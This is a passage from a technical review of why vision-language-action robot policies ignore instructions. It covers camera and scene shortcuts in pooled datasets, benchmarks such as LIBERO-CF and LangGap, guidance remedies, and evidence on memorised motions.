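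| Contents of each sub-dataset | C in bits | Normalized mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 task, 1 setting | 0 | 1 |
| 5 tasks, 1 setting | 4.6 | 0.46 |
| 4 tasks, 4 settings | 8 | 1/3 |
| 16 tasks, 16 settings | 16 | 1/5 |

Diversity lowers the score, but the mutual information is 1 bit in every row because the setting still determines which laboratory made a recording, however varied the recordings are. More variety makes that bit a smaller share of what the policy has to learn. Xing and colleagues hypothesize that a smaller share leads to weaker shortcuts, and they test this in their experiments.

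### When sub-datasets overlap

If the two sub-datasets share some tasks or settings, Xing and colleagues derive an upper limit:

normalized mutual information ≤ 1 − C / (C + 4 − K)

Here K is the sum of how much of each sub-dataset's data falls on shared values, counted once for tasks and once for settings. It ranges from 0, when nothing is shared, to 4, when everything is shared. The limit equals the earlier result at K = 0 and falls to zero at K = 4.

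The proof assumes that shared values add no mutual information. This is true if a shared task or setting is equally common in both sub-datasets, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose two laboratories both record mugs and bowls, from the left and from the right. The first uses a mug in 90% of its runs and the left camera in 90%, independently of each other, while the second uses each in 10%. Both objects and both views are shared, so the formula gives a limit of zero. But in the merged data, a view from the left goes with a mug 82% of the time, and the normalized mutual information is 0.32. To break the link between setting and task, the laboratories would therefore need to balance how often each task and setting appears, as well as record some of each other's tasks.

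The assumption that task and setting are independent within each sub-dataset is also doubtful for some of the real data. Xing and colleagues call it approximately valid because laboratories record under controlled conditions, but their Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon examples violate it in ways that strengthen the false cue.

### Why the image can outweigh the words

The instruction also predicts the right action in the merged data, and unlike the setting, it continues to do so in new scenes. Xing and colleagues explain why a policy would still rely on the setting by analysing a linear model, output = w₁u + w₂v + b, whose weights start at zero. At the first training step, each weight changes in proportion to the covariance of its input with the correct action. If the sub-datasets lie farther apart in the setting v than in the instruction u, the covariance is larger for v, and w₂ grows faster.

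For example, suppose the instruction is encoded as u = +1 for the spoon and −1 for the can, and the setting as v = +3 in the spoon's laboratory and −3 in the can's. The correct output is +1 for the spoon and −1 for the can. If the model's output is w₁u + w₂v, training from zero ends at w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.3, which fits all the data exactly. If the robot then receives the spoon instruction in the can's laboratory, the output is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, which is close to the action for the can.

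In Open X-Embodiment, instructions from different sub-datasets are fairly close together, because most are to pick, place, open or close something, while the images are farther apart. Xing and colleagues believe this is why the policies follow the image rather than the words. But they measured images and text with different networks, and neither network necessarily represents distances the way the trained policy does. A linear model's first step is also only a rough guide to a network with billions of parameters.

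### Breaking the pairing in simulation

Xing and colleagues then built their own pooled datasets from LIBERO-Spatial, whose ten tasks differ in where the target bowl starts. They removed the second bowl, leaving only the target. Each of two sub-datasets had its own set of bowl positions and its own range of camera angles, with 200 demonstrations per task. At test time, they combined bowl positions from one sub-dataset with camera angles from the other.

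They measured the success rate under the swap, and also a shortcut degree, which is the average of scores people gave the runs. People watched a video of each run and gave it 1 if the robot clearly did the task that went with the camera angle, 0.5 if its behaviour was mixed or hesitant, and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction, whether or not it succeeded.

They tested three policies:

- Diffusion Policy, which sees only images and receives no instruction;
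- MiniVLA, which they trained from scratch;
- π0, which had already trained on large robot datasets and which they fine-tuned.

When each sub-dataset covered a narrow range of camera angles and the two ranges were far apart, all three policies relied completely on the shortcut and never succeeded. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together reduced this reliance, and the policies began to complete the task only after the shortcut had faded. Adding more bowl positions to each sub-dataset helped the two VLAs but not Diffusion Policy, which Xing and colleagues attribute to its lack of language. π0 relied on the shortcut even though it had been pretrained on large robot datasets.

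Each scene contained only one bowl, so a policy that followed the shortcut went to a place with no bowl. It ignored what was visible in the scene as well as the instruction, and its error resembles going to a remembered location more than choosing the wrong object.

Variety can also do harm. When Xing and colleagues went from two camera angles to ten by giving each of the ten tasks its own angle, MiniVLA's success under the swap fell to zero. If the ten tasks were split evenly between the two original angles, that setup corresponds to the second row of the table, with a score of 0.46. With ten angles, each angle identifies exactly one task, and the score rises to 1. More camera angles help only if every task appears from several of them.

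The curves show the direction of these effects more reliably than their size. Xing and colleagues chose camera ranges near the point where each policy's behaviour changed, and the settings differ between policies, so the numbers cannot be compared across policies.

### Bridge data and synthetic views on a real arm

The same pattern appeared on a real AgileX PIPER arm. Xing and colleagues recorded 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, all from a left-hand camera, and 20 of putting a snack bag on it, all from a right-hand camera. Both bags were on the table every time. They fine-tuned π0 on these recordings and then swapped the cameras. As one remedy, they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both cameras, to serve as what they call a bridge between the sub-datasets. As another, they used an image model, ZeroNVS, to generate a version of every recorded image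 from the other camera's viewpoint.

| Training data for π0 | Shortcut degree | Success with swapped cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, one camera each | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| With a third object filmed from both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
| With synthetic views from the other camera | 0.15 | 0.55 |

Bridge data shows one instruction carried out from both angles. This teaches the policy that the angle alone does not determine the task, even though the data never shows the snack bag from the left.

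Xing and colleagues' theory does not predict which remedy works better. If the third object made up half of each sub-dataset, the normalized mutual information would fall from 1 to 0.4. The synthetic views would bring it to 0, because each task then appears equally often from both cameras. Yet the robot did better with the third object, possibly by chance. Each condition had ten runs, so if each success rate combines the two swapped conditions, the robot succeeded in 15 of 20 runs with the third object and 11 of 20 with the synthetic views. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the improvement over the original data, at least with the third object.

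The generated images may also have differed from real ones in ways the policy could detect, which would preserve part of the cue. ZeroNVS works from a single image, so it has to fill in whatever the original camera could not see. Gottam, Rueckert and Dave (2026), in *InfiNoVA*, documented errors of this kind in another single-image method, VISTA, which they had fine-tuned on their own robot's tasks. VISTA added two sponges from a stacking task to frames of a cube-moving task, and a bowl from the cube-moving task to frames of a sweeping task. The frames kept their original action labels, so such augmentation can create new false cues while removing an old one. Gottam and colleagues instead rebuilt each scene in 3D from five synchronised cameras and rendered new views from that model. Averaged over four real tasks, their policy succeeded 5.4 times as often from unfamiliar viewpoints as a policy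 trained with VISTA's images, and 1.7 times as often as one trained on the five real camera views.

### Swapping objects in the images

When each sub-dataset has its own target object, a program can swap the objects. Xing and colleagues tested this on the same arm with data in which several cues identified the target. The left camera always filmed a banana on a yellow tablecloth, and the right camera always filmed a watermelon without a tablecloth. Each recording had only one of the two on the table.

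A segmentation program cut the target object out of each image, and an image model filled in the gap. The program then pasted the other object into the same place and put the original back elsewhere as a distractor. In the test, both objects were on the table, and the instruction named the one that had never appeared in that setting.

The ordinary π0 had a shortcut degree of 0.8 on the real arm and 1.0 in SIMPLER, where it never followed the instruction. Training on the edited images lowered the score in both settings, to about 0.25 on the real arm. The researchers measured shortcut behaviour rather than success because precise image editing was difficult, so the result shows that the robot chose the wrong target less often, but not that it could reliably pick up the right one.

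### Later tests of the same idea

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest independent support in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*. They repeated the LIBERO camera test with a different VLA, which never completed the requested task when they swapped the views and had a shortcut degree of 0.73. They also paired target colours with camera angles on a real robot. After the swap, the basic policy followed the instruction in 29.7% of runs and did the task paired with the camera angle in 47.2%.

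Kim and colleagues also tested a version that had trained on images with altered viewpoints, backgrounds and lighting before fine-tuning. Its shortcut degree was still 0.65 and its success still zero, so in this case general variety in pretraining did not remove a false cue from the fine-tuning data. Training the policy on features that separate the task from the scene's appearance cut the shortcut degree to 0.05 and raised success to 0.58. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) likewise reports that a training objective linking different views of the same scene did better than fine-tuning on varied camera views alone. Both results suggest that changing the training method, as well as collecting more camera angles, can weaken such a cue.

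Varied camera angles can also help a robot whose camera never moves. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Viewpoint Generalization*, trained policies on four simulated tasks and always tested them from the original angle. Splitting the same number of recordings between that angle and two others, 20 degrees to either side, raised average success from 12.5% to 33.5%. With the extra cameras 60 degrees away, success was 18%. In an analysis of which image regions influenced the actions, the single-camera policies were more sensitive to the background. These results are consistent with Xing and colleagues' account, since each task appeared from all the angles. However, the test scenes did not pair a camera angle with a wrong task, so the gain may have come mainly from better perception of the objects.

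### From two sub-datasets to the whole collection

Xing and colleagues built datasets that paired tasks with camera angles and showed that the pairing misleads policies. The evidence that this kind of pairing explains the failures of policies trained on Open X-Embodiment is more indirect. They measured how fragmented the collection is, but acknowledge that they did not identify which feature the three policies relied on when they went for the Coke can. The scene, the camera angle, the objects and the robot's appearance could all have contributed.

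The robot's appearance is a particularly awkward cue because Bridge and RT-1 used different arms. The type of arm should not decide whether the robot fetches a spoon or a can, but it does affect which commands move the gripper correctly, so engineers cannot simply train the policy to ignore every difference between laboratories.

Xing and colleagues cite other developers' data choices as further support for their fragmentation account. Some developers used only a filtered part of Open X-Embodiment or gave its more fragmented sub-datasets less weight. The developers of π0.5 and Gemini Robotics, Google's VLA, largely avoided it and collected their own data under controlled conditions. These choices are consistent with the account, but developers may also have wanted cleaner demonstrations or data from their own robots.

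It is also unsettled whether adding more fragmented data makes policies worse, as Xing and colleagues warn it can. In the sink experiments by Gao and colleagues, however, more robot data helped OpenVLA with some kinds of change. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues question the opposite assumption, that more variety in tasks, robots and demonstrators is always better.

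An engineer could test this explanation of the original failure by changing one feature of the simulated scene at a time. If replacing the table and background made the policies reach for the spoon, but replacing the arm or moving the camera did not, the table and background would be the cue. If no single change were enough, the policies would probably be relying on several cues, and varying only the camera angle would leave the others in place.

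## The view that the scene outweighs the instruction

A familiar scene can reveal the task, just as a laboratory's camera angle can. Fang and colleagues argue that a policy learns to associate each scene with the task it practised there, and that a different instruction then has too little influence to change its behaviour. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* uses the term "scene shortcut" for cases where an arm still performs the scene's original task after the instruction has changed. On this account, the robot may be perceiving every object correctly when it performs the wrong task.

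### A prior from the images and a correction from the words

Fang and colleagues split the policy's choice of action into two factors. With o for the images, ℓ for the instruction and a for the action,

P(a | o, ℓ) ∝ P(a | o) × P(ℓ | a, o)

The first factor is a vision-only prior, the probability of an action given the images alone. The second is a language term that measures how well the instruction fits that action in that scene.

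Suppose a robot has practised picking up a red mug in a scene that also contains a bowl, and the user now asks for the bowl. Let the prior be 0.95 for the mug and 0.05 for the bowl, and let the language term be 0.2 for the mug and 0.8 for the bowl. The products are 0.19 and 0.04, so the robot still goes to the mug about 83% of the time. The language term would have to favour the bowl by more than 19 to 1 to make it the likelier choice.

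A VLA does not compute these factors separately, and Fang and colleagues offer the formula only as a conceptual view. They give two reasons why the prior might dominate. The prior concentrates on the few tasks that developers recorded in each scene, and an instruction typically enters the model as a few dozen tokens, while the images supply hundreds or thousands. The second reason is weaker, because vision-language models have a similar imbalance when they answer short questions about large images. The lack of variety in the training instructions may matter more. *LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) cites an audit of VLA training datasets in which fewer than 2% of the instructions were linguistically unique.

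### Removing the instruction

If the prior dominates, a policy should still do well without an instruction. When Fang and colleagues tested policies without instructions, average success across the four LIBERO suites fell from 97.1% to 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 96.9% to 51.7% for π0.5, and from 94.2% to 18.5% for π0.

On LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT both fell to about 10%, which is what a policy would score by doing the same one of the ten tasks every time. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) finds from LIBERO's task files that the scene largely determines the task even in LIBERO-Long, where eight of the nine scenes have only one task. Policies can probably infer the task from the scene outside LIBERO too, since *LangForce* reports that a vision-only model reached a training loss comparable to the full model's on two real-robot datasets.

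π0's low score might suggest that it relies on language more than the other two. But an empty instruction is also an unusual input, and a policy can fail on it without having understood normal instructions. A better test is to give the policy a sensible instruction that does not match the scene's usual task.

### LIBERO-CF

Fang and colleagues built such a test, LIBERO-CF. It keeps LIBERO's layouts and replaces the usual instructions with counterfactual ones. Its 50 tasks form four suites:

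- CF-Spatial (15 tasks) targets objects that were only background in the original task.
- CF-Object (10 tasks) asks for a different object.
- CF-Long (10 tasks) has several steps and new targets.
- CF-OOD (15 tasks) uses objects that did not appear in fine-tuning.

The experimenters ran 50 trials per task and measured the grounding rate, which is the share of trials in which the gripper touches the relevant object, and the success rate, which is the share in which the robot completes the task. They calculated both rates for the task in the instruction (the "faithful" score) and for the scene's original task (the "biased" score). The table gives averages over the four suites.

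| Model | Touched requested object | Touched original target | Completed requested task | Completed original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% | 56.1% | 13.8% | 39.3% |

The last column is the strongest evidence for the scene view. OpenVLA-OFT completed the original task in 78.6% of trials even though the instruction asked for something else. A robot that could not see the objects or control its arm would not do this. π0 also touched the original target more than twice as often as the requested object, so its poor score without an instruction does not show that it follows instructions well.

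Results varied widely between suites. π0.5 touched the requested object in 51.6% of CF-Long trials but only 11.4% of CF-Object trials, and X-VLA completed 47.6% of the CF-Long tasks but none in CF-Object. Fang and colleagues conclude that models rely on the scene to varying degrees.

The biased score may also include some trips caused by the instruction rather than the scene. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* reports that, when the instruction named a different object in a LIBERO-Object scene, OpenVLA-OFT and two other models went to the original target's place. π0 and, in most trials, π0.5 went to the place where the newly requested object had stood in training. If the original target is in that place, the biased score attributes the trip to the scene, although the arm went there because of the instruction.

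The same pattern appears in world action models, a related family that also learns to predict how the scene will change. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) ran LIBERO-CF on these models, and one of them, LingBot-VA, averaged 12.3% on the faithful score and 48.1% on the biased one. A method that strengthens the instruction changed these scores to 29.8% and 28.9%, with almost no loss on ordinary LIBERO.

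### Removing the original target

Fang and colleagues tested whether the original target attracts the arm by removing that target from the CF-Spatial scenes and leaving the instructions unchanged. Averaged over OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5, the grounding rate rose from 39.0% to 64.4% and success from 20.0% to 40.0%. All three models improved, which supports the claim that the familiar object interferes with instruction following.

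However, this result does not show that the instruction gained influence, because a policy that grasps whatever is available will also touch the requested object more often when there are fewer objects on the table. OpenVLA-OFT still touched the requested object in only 31.9% of trials, so removing other objects was not enough to make the model follow the instruction.

### Counterfactual Action Guidance

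Fang and colleagues also propose a remedy that leaves the VLA's weights unchanged. Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG) runs two policies on the same images, one with the instruction and one without, and exaggerates the difference between their outputs:

a_CAG = a_uncond + ω ( a_cond − a_uncond )

Here a_cond is the action chunk predicted with the instruction, a_uncond is the chunk predicted from the images alone, and ω is the guidance scale. With ω = 1 the result is the ordinary policy, and a larger ω gives the instruction more weight.

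For a one-dimensional example, suppose the original target is straight ahead of the gripper, at 0 cm, and the requested object is 20 cm to the right. The table shows where three imaginary policies would send the gripper.

| Policy | Images alone | With instruction | CAG, ω = 1.5 | CAG, ω = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds partly to the instruction | 0 cm | 12 cm | 18 cm | 36 cm |
| Barely responds | 0 cm | 6 cm | 9 cm | 18 cm |
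| Does not respond | 0 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm |

A guidance scale of 1.5 nearly corrects the first policy, while a scale of 3 overcorrects it. The second policy needs a scale of 3, and no scale helps the third. Fang and colleagues likewise used 1.5 for π0 and π0.5 but 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, and found that too much guidance makes the arm less accurate.

The policy without the instruction can be the same VLA with the text left out, which needs no training, or a separate vision-only model fine-tuned on the same demonstrations. The separate model generally worked better. These are its results on LIBERO-CF:

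| Model | Touched requested object | Completed requested task | Completed original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% → 11.3% | 0.4% → 2.1% | 78.6% → 41.0% |
| π0 | 28.8% → 37.3% | 9.6% → 10.4% | 45.0% → 25.8% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% → 46.3% | 13.2% → 21.7% | 60.9% → 36.2% |

For every model, the guidance cut success at the original task by much more than it raised success at the requested one. With OpenVLA-OFT, success fell by 38 points on the original task and rose by less than 2 on the requested one. Much of the effect was therefore to disrupt the familiar behaviour without replacing it with the right one. One would expect this if OpenVLA-OFT's output hardly depends on the instruction, as in the last two rows of the example.

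In image generation, this kind of guidance commonly uses one model trained with the text randomly left out, so that it can predict both with and without text. When π0.5 was trained this way and run with guidance, it touched the requested object in only 9.5% of CF-Spatial trials, compared with 39.3% for the unmodified model. Fang and colleagues attribute the drop to the training, which they say further weakened the model's link to language.

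Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW*, object that guidance of this kind only reweights what the policy already proposes, so it cannot take the gripper to an object outside those proposals. Their own tool locates the requested object with a separate module, moves the gripper to a nearby position from which grasps began in the demonstrations, then returns control to the unchanged policy. They tested it on LIBERO tasks with one element changed, such as the object or the scene. On its own, π0.5 succeeded in 94.0% of the original tasks and 39.0% of the changed ones. The tool raised success on the changed tasks by up to 56.8 percentage points across the models tested. The policies had evidently kept much of their manipulation skill and mainly needed to reach the right place. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* objects instead that removing the whole instruction mixes a helpful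 effect of the words with a harmful one.

### Wrong choices on a real arm

Fang and colleagues then fine-tuned π0.5 for a real Franka arm. In each scene, one task had 20 demonstrations and two others had one each, or none if they involved unfamiliar objects. CAG raised the grounding rate by 9.4 points and success by 17.2 points on average.

Their trial-by-trial results also show which wrong object the arm chose. In five of the scenes, the instruction named one of three objects. Together these scenes supply 100 trials with a rarely or never practised instruction:

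| | Requested object | Original target | Third object |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 64 | 23 | 13 |
| π0.5 with CAG | 77 | 14 | 9 |

If the scene outweighs the instruction, errors should favour the original target, and 23 of 36 did. But 15 of those came from a single scene with three identical white cups, where the practised task was to take the middle one. The other 13 errors went to an object that the robot had practised once or never. When asked for the corn can in the bowl, for example, the arm went to the can on the plate in five of ten trials and never to the can on the table, which it had practised. A habit tied to the scene cannot explain these 13 errors, which look more like a failure to link the words to the right object.

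The scene's influence was clearer in a two-step task. After demonstrations of putting an apple and then a banana on a tray, the experimenters asked the robot for only the apple. It still added the banana in eight of ten trials, and CAG reduced this to three.

### Translated instructions

Another way to weaken the instruction is to translate it. In *When Does Language Matter?*, Dong, Han and colleagues (2026) used Google Translate to translate LIBERO's instructions into nine other languages. In English, both of their models scored above 93% on every suite. The table gives the range of scores across the nine translations beside the scores that Fang and colleagues obtained with no instruction.

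| Suite | OpenVLA-OFT, translated | OpenVLA-OFT, no instruction | π0.5, translated | π0.5, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 49–64% | 83% | 68–75% | 68% |
| Object | 73–98% | 98% | 68–81% | 57% |
| Goal | 6–15% | 10% | 11–17% | 10% |
| Long | 65–84% | 85% | 71–78% | 72% |

Translation ruined LIBERO-Goal, where only the words distinguish the tasks. On LIBERO-Object, OpenVLA-OFT lost less than one point with Spanish instructions.

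In the same comparison, OpenVLA-OFT did worse on LIBERO-Object with an Arabic instruction (73%) than with none (98%), and on LIBERO-Spatial it did worse with every translation than with no instruction. The scene view does not predict this. The instruction does affect this policy, but unfamiliar text seems to disturb its movements without conveying the task. Poor translation is an unlikely cause, because when Dong and colleagues translated the instructions back into English, the models' predictions matched those for the original wording 98 to 99% of the time.

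Dong and colleagues examined 100 failures and identified the first unrecoverable error in each. In 53 cases it occurred during the movement towards the target, compared with 18 during the grasp. They interpret the movement errors as failures to link the instruction to the right object or place, though an arm that aimed for the right object and missed would fall into the same category.

They also measured, at each moment, how sensitive the action was to the instruction compared with the images. The instruction mattered much more at some moments than at others, as in the scooping task, where the robot needs the words only once it holds the spoon. When the action is sensitive to the instruction, their correction shifts the policy's internal state towards states that English instructions had produced. It raised π0.5's average to about 80% in every language, with 52 to 62% on LIBERO-Goal. OpenVLA-OFT's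 average rose to between 63 and 71%, but its gains came from the suites in which the scene already identifies the task, and its score on LIBERO-Goal stayed at 11 to 16%.

### Several tasks in one scene

LangGap, the benchmark by Hou and Zhao, adds 59 new tasks to the 40 in LIBERO's four suites. Each new task starts from exactly the same scene as an original one, and only the instruction differs. If a scene has k tasks, a policy that ignores language can succeed at no more than 1 in k. π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of trials on the original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones. The result depended on which part of the instruction changed:

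| Change | Example | Tasks | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | The ramekin instead of the bowl | 38 | 29.3% |
| Destination | Onto the stove instead of the plate | 13 | 0% |
| Description of position | The bowl beside the plate instead of the bowl beside the ramekin | 5 | 11.0% |
| Action | Open a drawer instead of moving the bowl | 3 | 31.7% |

π0.5 failed all 260 trials with a new destination. LIBERO-Goal includes putting a bowl on a stove, so the movement was probably not entirely new to the model, which makes the zero more striking. Hou and Zhao conclude that the model almost completely ignores the words for the destination. They report only success, however, so their figures do not show whether the bowl ended up at the original destination.

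The size of the effect depends on which tasks the benchmark includes. When the instruction asked for a different object in LIBERO-Object scenes, π0.5 completed 37.7% of trials in LangGap but only 5.8% in LIBERO-CF.

Hou and Zhao then tried to repair π0.5 by fine-tuning it on demonstrations of the new tasks. Training on a single new task raised its success from 3.75% to 90%, which they attribute to memorisation. Training on five new tasks and one original raised success on the new ones from 0% to 28%, but with all 40 original tasks included, success on the new ones was only 4%, which they describe as dilution. They trained on a single graphics card with small batches and updated only a small set of added weights, so a larger training run might have done better.

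### Whether the training data ever required language

One objection to these results is that most LIBERO scenes did not require the policies to use language, so it is unsurprising that they neglect it. On this view, LIBERO-CF measures a gap in the fine-tuning data and provides little evidence about what VLAs can learn.

Even if this view is right, the failure is not harmless. Fang and colleagues argue that developers cannot anticipate every task a user will request, and that VLAs are promising because pretraining is supposed to cover the rest. In their tests, fine-tuning on a few tasks per scene largely prevented pretraining from doing so.

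Testing the objection requires training scenes in which the instruction matters. *InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simulated benchmark of this kind. Every scene offers at least two plausible, physically possible actions, only one of which fits the instruction. Some scenes have objects from six categories. Others have three objects of the same kind that differ in colour, size, shape or material, or two of the same kind on different sides of a reference object. A fourth type of task also makes the destination ambiguous.

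Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 100 demonstrations per task and tested them on new layouts. They scored reaching and lifting separately. The table shows how often the gripper came close to the requested object in the three picking tasks.

| What identifies the object | Candidates | π0 | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 | Motus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category | 6 | 34% | 82% | 76% | 41% |
| Attribute, such as colour | 3 | 44% | 81% | 76% | 69% |
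| Position relative to another object | 2 | 36% | 46% | 50% | 51% |

π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 chose far better than chance by category and attribute. With two candidates, a random choice would be right about half the time, so the last row gives no sign that any of the models understood phrases such as "left of". GR00T N1.7 rarely lifted what it reached (17% in the category task), which is a failure of control.

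Zhao and colleagues kept 100 scenes fixed and changed only π0.5's instruction. The model reached the requested object in 74% of trials with the original instruction and in 72% when the instruction named another visible object. On LIBERO-CF, by contrast, it mostly returned to the original target. The comparison shows that π0.5 does not always neglect language. The difference is probably due to training scenes that require language, but Zhao and colleagues also kept fine-tuning light to preserve the model's pretrained abilities, and that may have contributed.

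Even in these scenes, when the instruction was empty or named an object that was not there, π0.5 still reached for some object in 99 to 100% of trials and lifted one in about 65%. The instruction determined which object it took, but seeing graspable objects was enough to start a grasp.

Zhao and colleagues also found that in 15 of the 18 trials in which π0.5 failed to reach the requested category, it lifted another object that shared an obvious feature with the right one, such as colour or shape. Asked for the "yellow lemon", for example, it went for a yellow lotion bottle. It had acted on the word "yellow" but not "lemon", rather than repeating a task it had learned to associate with the scene.

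## The view that the robot repeats a learned motion

Some researchers doubt that a robot arm is looking for anything when it goes for a yellow bottle instead of the yellow lemon the user wants, even though it seems to be. In their view, a familiar scene or word triggers a movement that the policy learned in training, and the arm carries it out whether or not the right object is there. If so, the phrase "wrong goal" is inaccurate, because the robot isn't pursuing a goal.

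*Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (2025) hypothesizes that policies that generate actions by refining noise, as many VLAs do, work like lookup tables. Under this hypothesis, the policy finds the training image that most resembles the current one and outputs the actions recorded with it. Even when the researchers showed a policy pictures of cats and dogs, it produced an action sequence from its training data. They consider this memorization useful because the arm can react to what it sees without inventing new actions.

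A policy that works like a lookup table chooses its action afresh from each new image, so it can change course, while a policy that replays a recorded motion finishes it whatever happens. Robotics papers use "replay" and "memorization" for both, and evidence that a policy works like a lookup table is often no evidence that it replays a motion.

### What LIBERO-PRO changed

*LIBERO-PRO* described the arm that reached for a missing bottle of salad dressing. The paper tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 on altered versions of the LIBERO tasks, with 50 attempts per task. All three models score above 90% on the original tasks.

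| Change | What varies | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Colour, texture or size | Partly stable, depending on model and suite |
| Position | Where the objects start | On LIBERO-Goal, 0% for OpenVLA and π0, 38% for π0.5 |
| Wording | A paraphrase with the same meaning | Partly stable, depending on model and suite |
| Task | A new target or action made from familiar parts | Close to zero |
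| Environment | Background, lighting or texture | Differs from model to model |

Success fell to zero for OpenVLA and π0 once the target had moved more than 0.2 units, and for π0.5 at roughly 0.4 units. The models also failed to combine tasks they had practised. One model could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when told to do both in a single instruction.

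*LIBERO-PRO* calls the stability under changed objects and wording "illusory robustness" and attributes it largely to overfitting. The reasoning is that a policy that ignores an object's appearance will not notice a new colour, and a policy that ignores the words will not notice a paraphrase. But a policy that understood the task would pass these tests too:

| Change | A fixed movement | A policy that follows the instruction |
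|---|---|---|
| New colour for the bowl | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Reworded instruction | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Bowl in a new place | Fails | Succeeds |
| New task in the same scene | Fails | Succeeds |

Stability in the first two rows is therefore a sign of memorization only when the same model fails in the last two, as these models mostly did. *LIBERO-PRO* is also inconsistent about the effect of rewording, since its introduction describes the models as severely sensitive to minimal paraphrasing.

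Its other evidence is individual examples without counts. In one, the experimenters replaced the salad dressing with a can of alphabet soup, and the arm picked up the soup. A stored movement would produce this result, but so would a policy that picks up whatever is in that spot. The displacement results also fit a stored movement poorly. If the units are metres, as is usual in simulators of this kind, OpenVLA and π0 tolerated shifts of up to 20 cm, which would make a fixed movement miss.

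### When "red" means down

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that a policy's movement seems to depend on a single word. In a simulated coffee-making task, a red object and a blue object occupied the top and bottom positions. Some instructions named a position ("top" or "bottom") and others a colour. During training, the word "red" was paired with a downward movement. When the test used colour instructions, the red object was at the top. The policies had trained on all the objects and positions, so none of the movements was new.

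The table shows how often each model grasped the right object. The last two rows show what two simple rules would score and are not measurements.

| | "top" | "bottom" | "red" | "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| *Rule: always take the upper object* | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| *Rule: each word triggers its training movement* | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

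GR00T-N1.6 comes very close to the last rule. Its perfect scores on "top" and "bottom" are therefore not evidence that it understands spatial words, because a robot that always moves up when it is told "top" will be right in every layout. If it also learned to move down whenever it is told "red", it would be wrong in layouts where the red object is at the top.

Guessing would score about 50%, so a policy that scores far below that must distinguish the objects in some way to avoid the right one so consistently. The paper does not state the number of runs behind these scores, but all of them are multiples of 5%, which would fit 20 runs each. If so, the chance of guessing correctly at most once is about 1 in 50,000. Because the object GR00T-N1.6 doesn't choose is the right one 95% of the time, its choices carry as much information about the right object as those of a model that scores 95%.

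A policy that prefers one position would also score far below 50%, but only for one of the two colour words. Being-H0.5 does something like this, since it does well whenever the right object is at the top. GR00T-N1.6 failed on both colours, so its choice must have depended on the word.

The 50% baseline assumes that every run ends in a grasp. A policy that stalls will score below 50% even if it follows no rule, and π0.5 often stopped early. The paper hypothesizes that "red" pulled π0.5 down while the image pulled it up, and that the two commands cancelled out. For GR00T-N1.6, the paper reports downward movement, so stalling is an unlikely explanation.

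The researchers froze GR00T-N1.6's image encoder and language model during fine-tuning and updated only the connecting layers and the action head, so the link between "red" and "down" formed in the parts that turn the backbone's features into movement. Keeping a pretrained backbone intact evidently does not prevent such links. It is also unclear whether the robot responds to the word by making a learned movement or by going to a particular place, as in the instruction shortcut, because the lower position stayed the same.

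### Sequences that run on without their objects

A stored movement can also span several steps. In another simulated task in the same study, the models practised packing a burger followed by either fries or a drink, and were then tested on packing fries followed by a drink. GR00T-N1.6 succeeded in 75% and 40% of runs on the practised sequences and in 15% on the new one. π0.5 succeeded in 60%, 45% and 5%. The models tended to start with the burger, as every demonstration had.

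In a variation, training always began with two burgers on the table, and the robot went for the fries when one burger remained. When the experimenters started a run with a single burger, the models skipped it and went for the fries. A robot replaying a fixed sequence of motions would have started with the burger. The movement instead depended on the image, as the lookup hypothesis would predict.

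The researchers then fine-tuned π0.5 on 100 demonstrations with a real SO101 arm, which had to put a lemon, or a lemon and a mangosteen, into a basket. When they moved a fruit to an unfamiliar place, the arm still grasped at coordinates it had memorized from training. When the mangosteen was missing, the arm packed the lemon and then closed its gripper on air where the mangosteen should have been.

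Other runs on the same arm are hard to explain as replays of a learned motion. When the lemon was missing, the arm skipped it and packed the mangosteen. When the fruit was already in the basket, the arm stayed still. In 85% of simulated trials, π0.5 also left a red block alone when it was in an apple's usual place. So the policy used the image to decide whether to start a movement, and sometimes which one, but used remembered coordinates to decide where the movement ended.

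### Replay from the arm's own position

Many policies receive proprioceptive readings from the arm, such as its joint angles or hand position, as well as camera images. These readings are exact, and in a narrow set of demonstrations they may predict the next action almost perfectly. If the gripper always closed at the same height above the floor, the policy could decide when to close it from the height reading alone.

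Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, fine-tuned π0 to put a pen in a holder on a table 80 cm high, then changed the table's height to test this view. Each figure is the number of successes in 30 trials.

| What π0 received | 80 cm | 72 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and readings | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Images and readings corrected for the table height | 30 | 30 | 30 |
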